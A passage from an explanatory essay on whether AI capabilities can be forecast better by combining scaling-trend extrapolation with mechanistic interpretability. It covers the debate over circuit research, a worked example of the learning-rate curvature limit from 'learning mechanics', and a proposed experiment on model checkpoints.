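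Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. The Chinchilla study took months and produced only a partial explanation. Google DeepMind lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders after disappointing results, including a test in which the autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, as the work on persona vectors does. This still means examining the model's internals, but at a coarser level than circuits.

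Their argument about length seems weaker to me for forecasting than for full understanding. A forecaster who wants to know whether a model will continue a repeated sequence needs to understand the induction head and can ignore nearly all the other weights. The comparison with weather does not favour forecasting from trends alone either, because meteorologists predict tomorrow's weather from equations for pressure, heat and moving air, not by extending last week's temperatures.

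In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) hope for equations of that kind. They argue that a theory they call learning mechanics is emerging, which describes training through averages over many weights and examples, as physics describes a gas by its pressure.

One of their examples concerns the curvature of the loss, meaning how steeply it bends as the weights change. When researchers train a network on its whole dataset at every step, the greatest curvature usually rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stays there. Imagine a weight at distance x from its best value, with curvature λ. The gradient is λx, so one step of training changes the distance to

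new x = (1 − ηλ) · x

If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.01, this happens when the curvature is above 200. In a real network, the overshooting also pushes the weights towards regions where the loss curves less, which keeps the curvature near the limit.

Theorists have also worked out how to scale a network's settings so that the best learning rate stays nearly the same as the network gets wider. This already lets developers predict the best learning rate for a large model by finding it on a small one.

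Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably predict the exponent of a scaling law from the data and architecture before training some models. They compare such laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers found in their measurements long before anyone could explain them. They also expect the theory, which deals with quantities such as loss and curvature, to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They think that circuit research could connect the two levels, as biology connects physics to behaviour, and that a theory of training could explain why circuits form.

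By contrast, Sharkey and colleagues, who defend circuit research and wrote a few months before Hendrycks and Hiscott, expect knowledge of mechanisms to help most where nobody has tested a model, as with the lookup table and the column procedure on longer numbers. They don't claim that the field can forecast new capabilities now, but they hope it will in the long term.

Some defenders also ask for more time. Hendrycks and Hiscott were responding to an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who was optimistic that researchers would have an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. On that schedule, it is too early to call the effort a failure, but a tool that arrives in the 2030s won't help anyone forecast the next model.

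### Combining the two

A forecaster could combine trends and mechanisms by adding a measurement from inside small models to a curve fitted to those models' scores. None of the studies described so far has shown that this makes forecasts for larger models more accurate.

A few mechanistic results come close. Li and colleagues' tracking head provided information beyond the training settings, but their models were all small and they did not extrapolate a trend to larger ones. The argument that models with a fixed-size memory copy badly pointed to a weakness that average scores would have hidden, but it concerned a change in architecture rather than size.

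Researchers could conveniently run the missing experiment by building on the work of Snell and colleagues. They could search the same checkpoints with 3 billion weights for parts of the circuits that the larger models use, and fix a rule for making forecasts from what they find. They could then test whether the rule reduces the error on new tasks or extends the forecast's range beyond a factor of four. The tasks that Lourie and colleagues found irregular would be a harder test, because forecasts based on trends alone do badly on them and knowledge of mechanisms could help the most.
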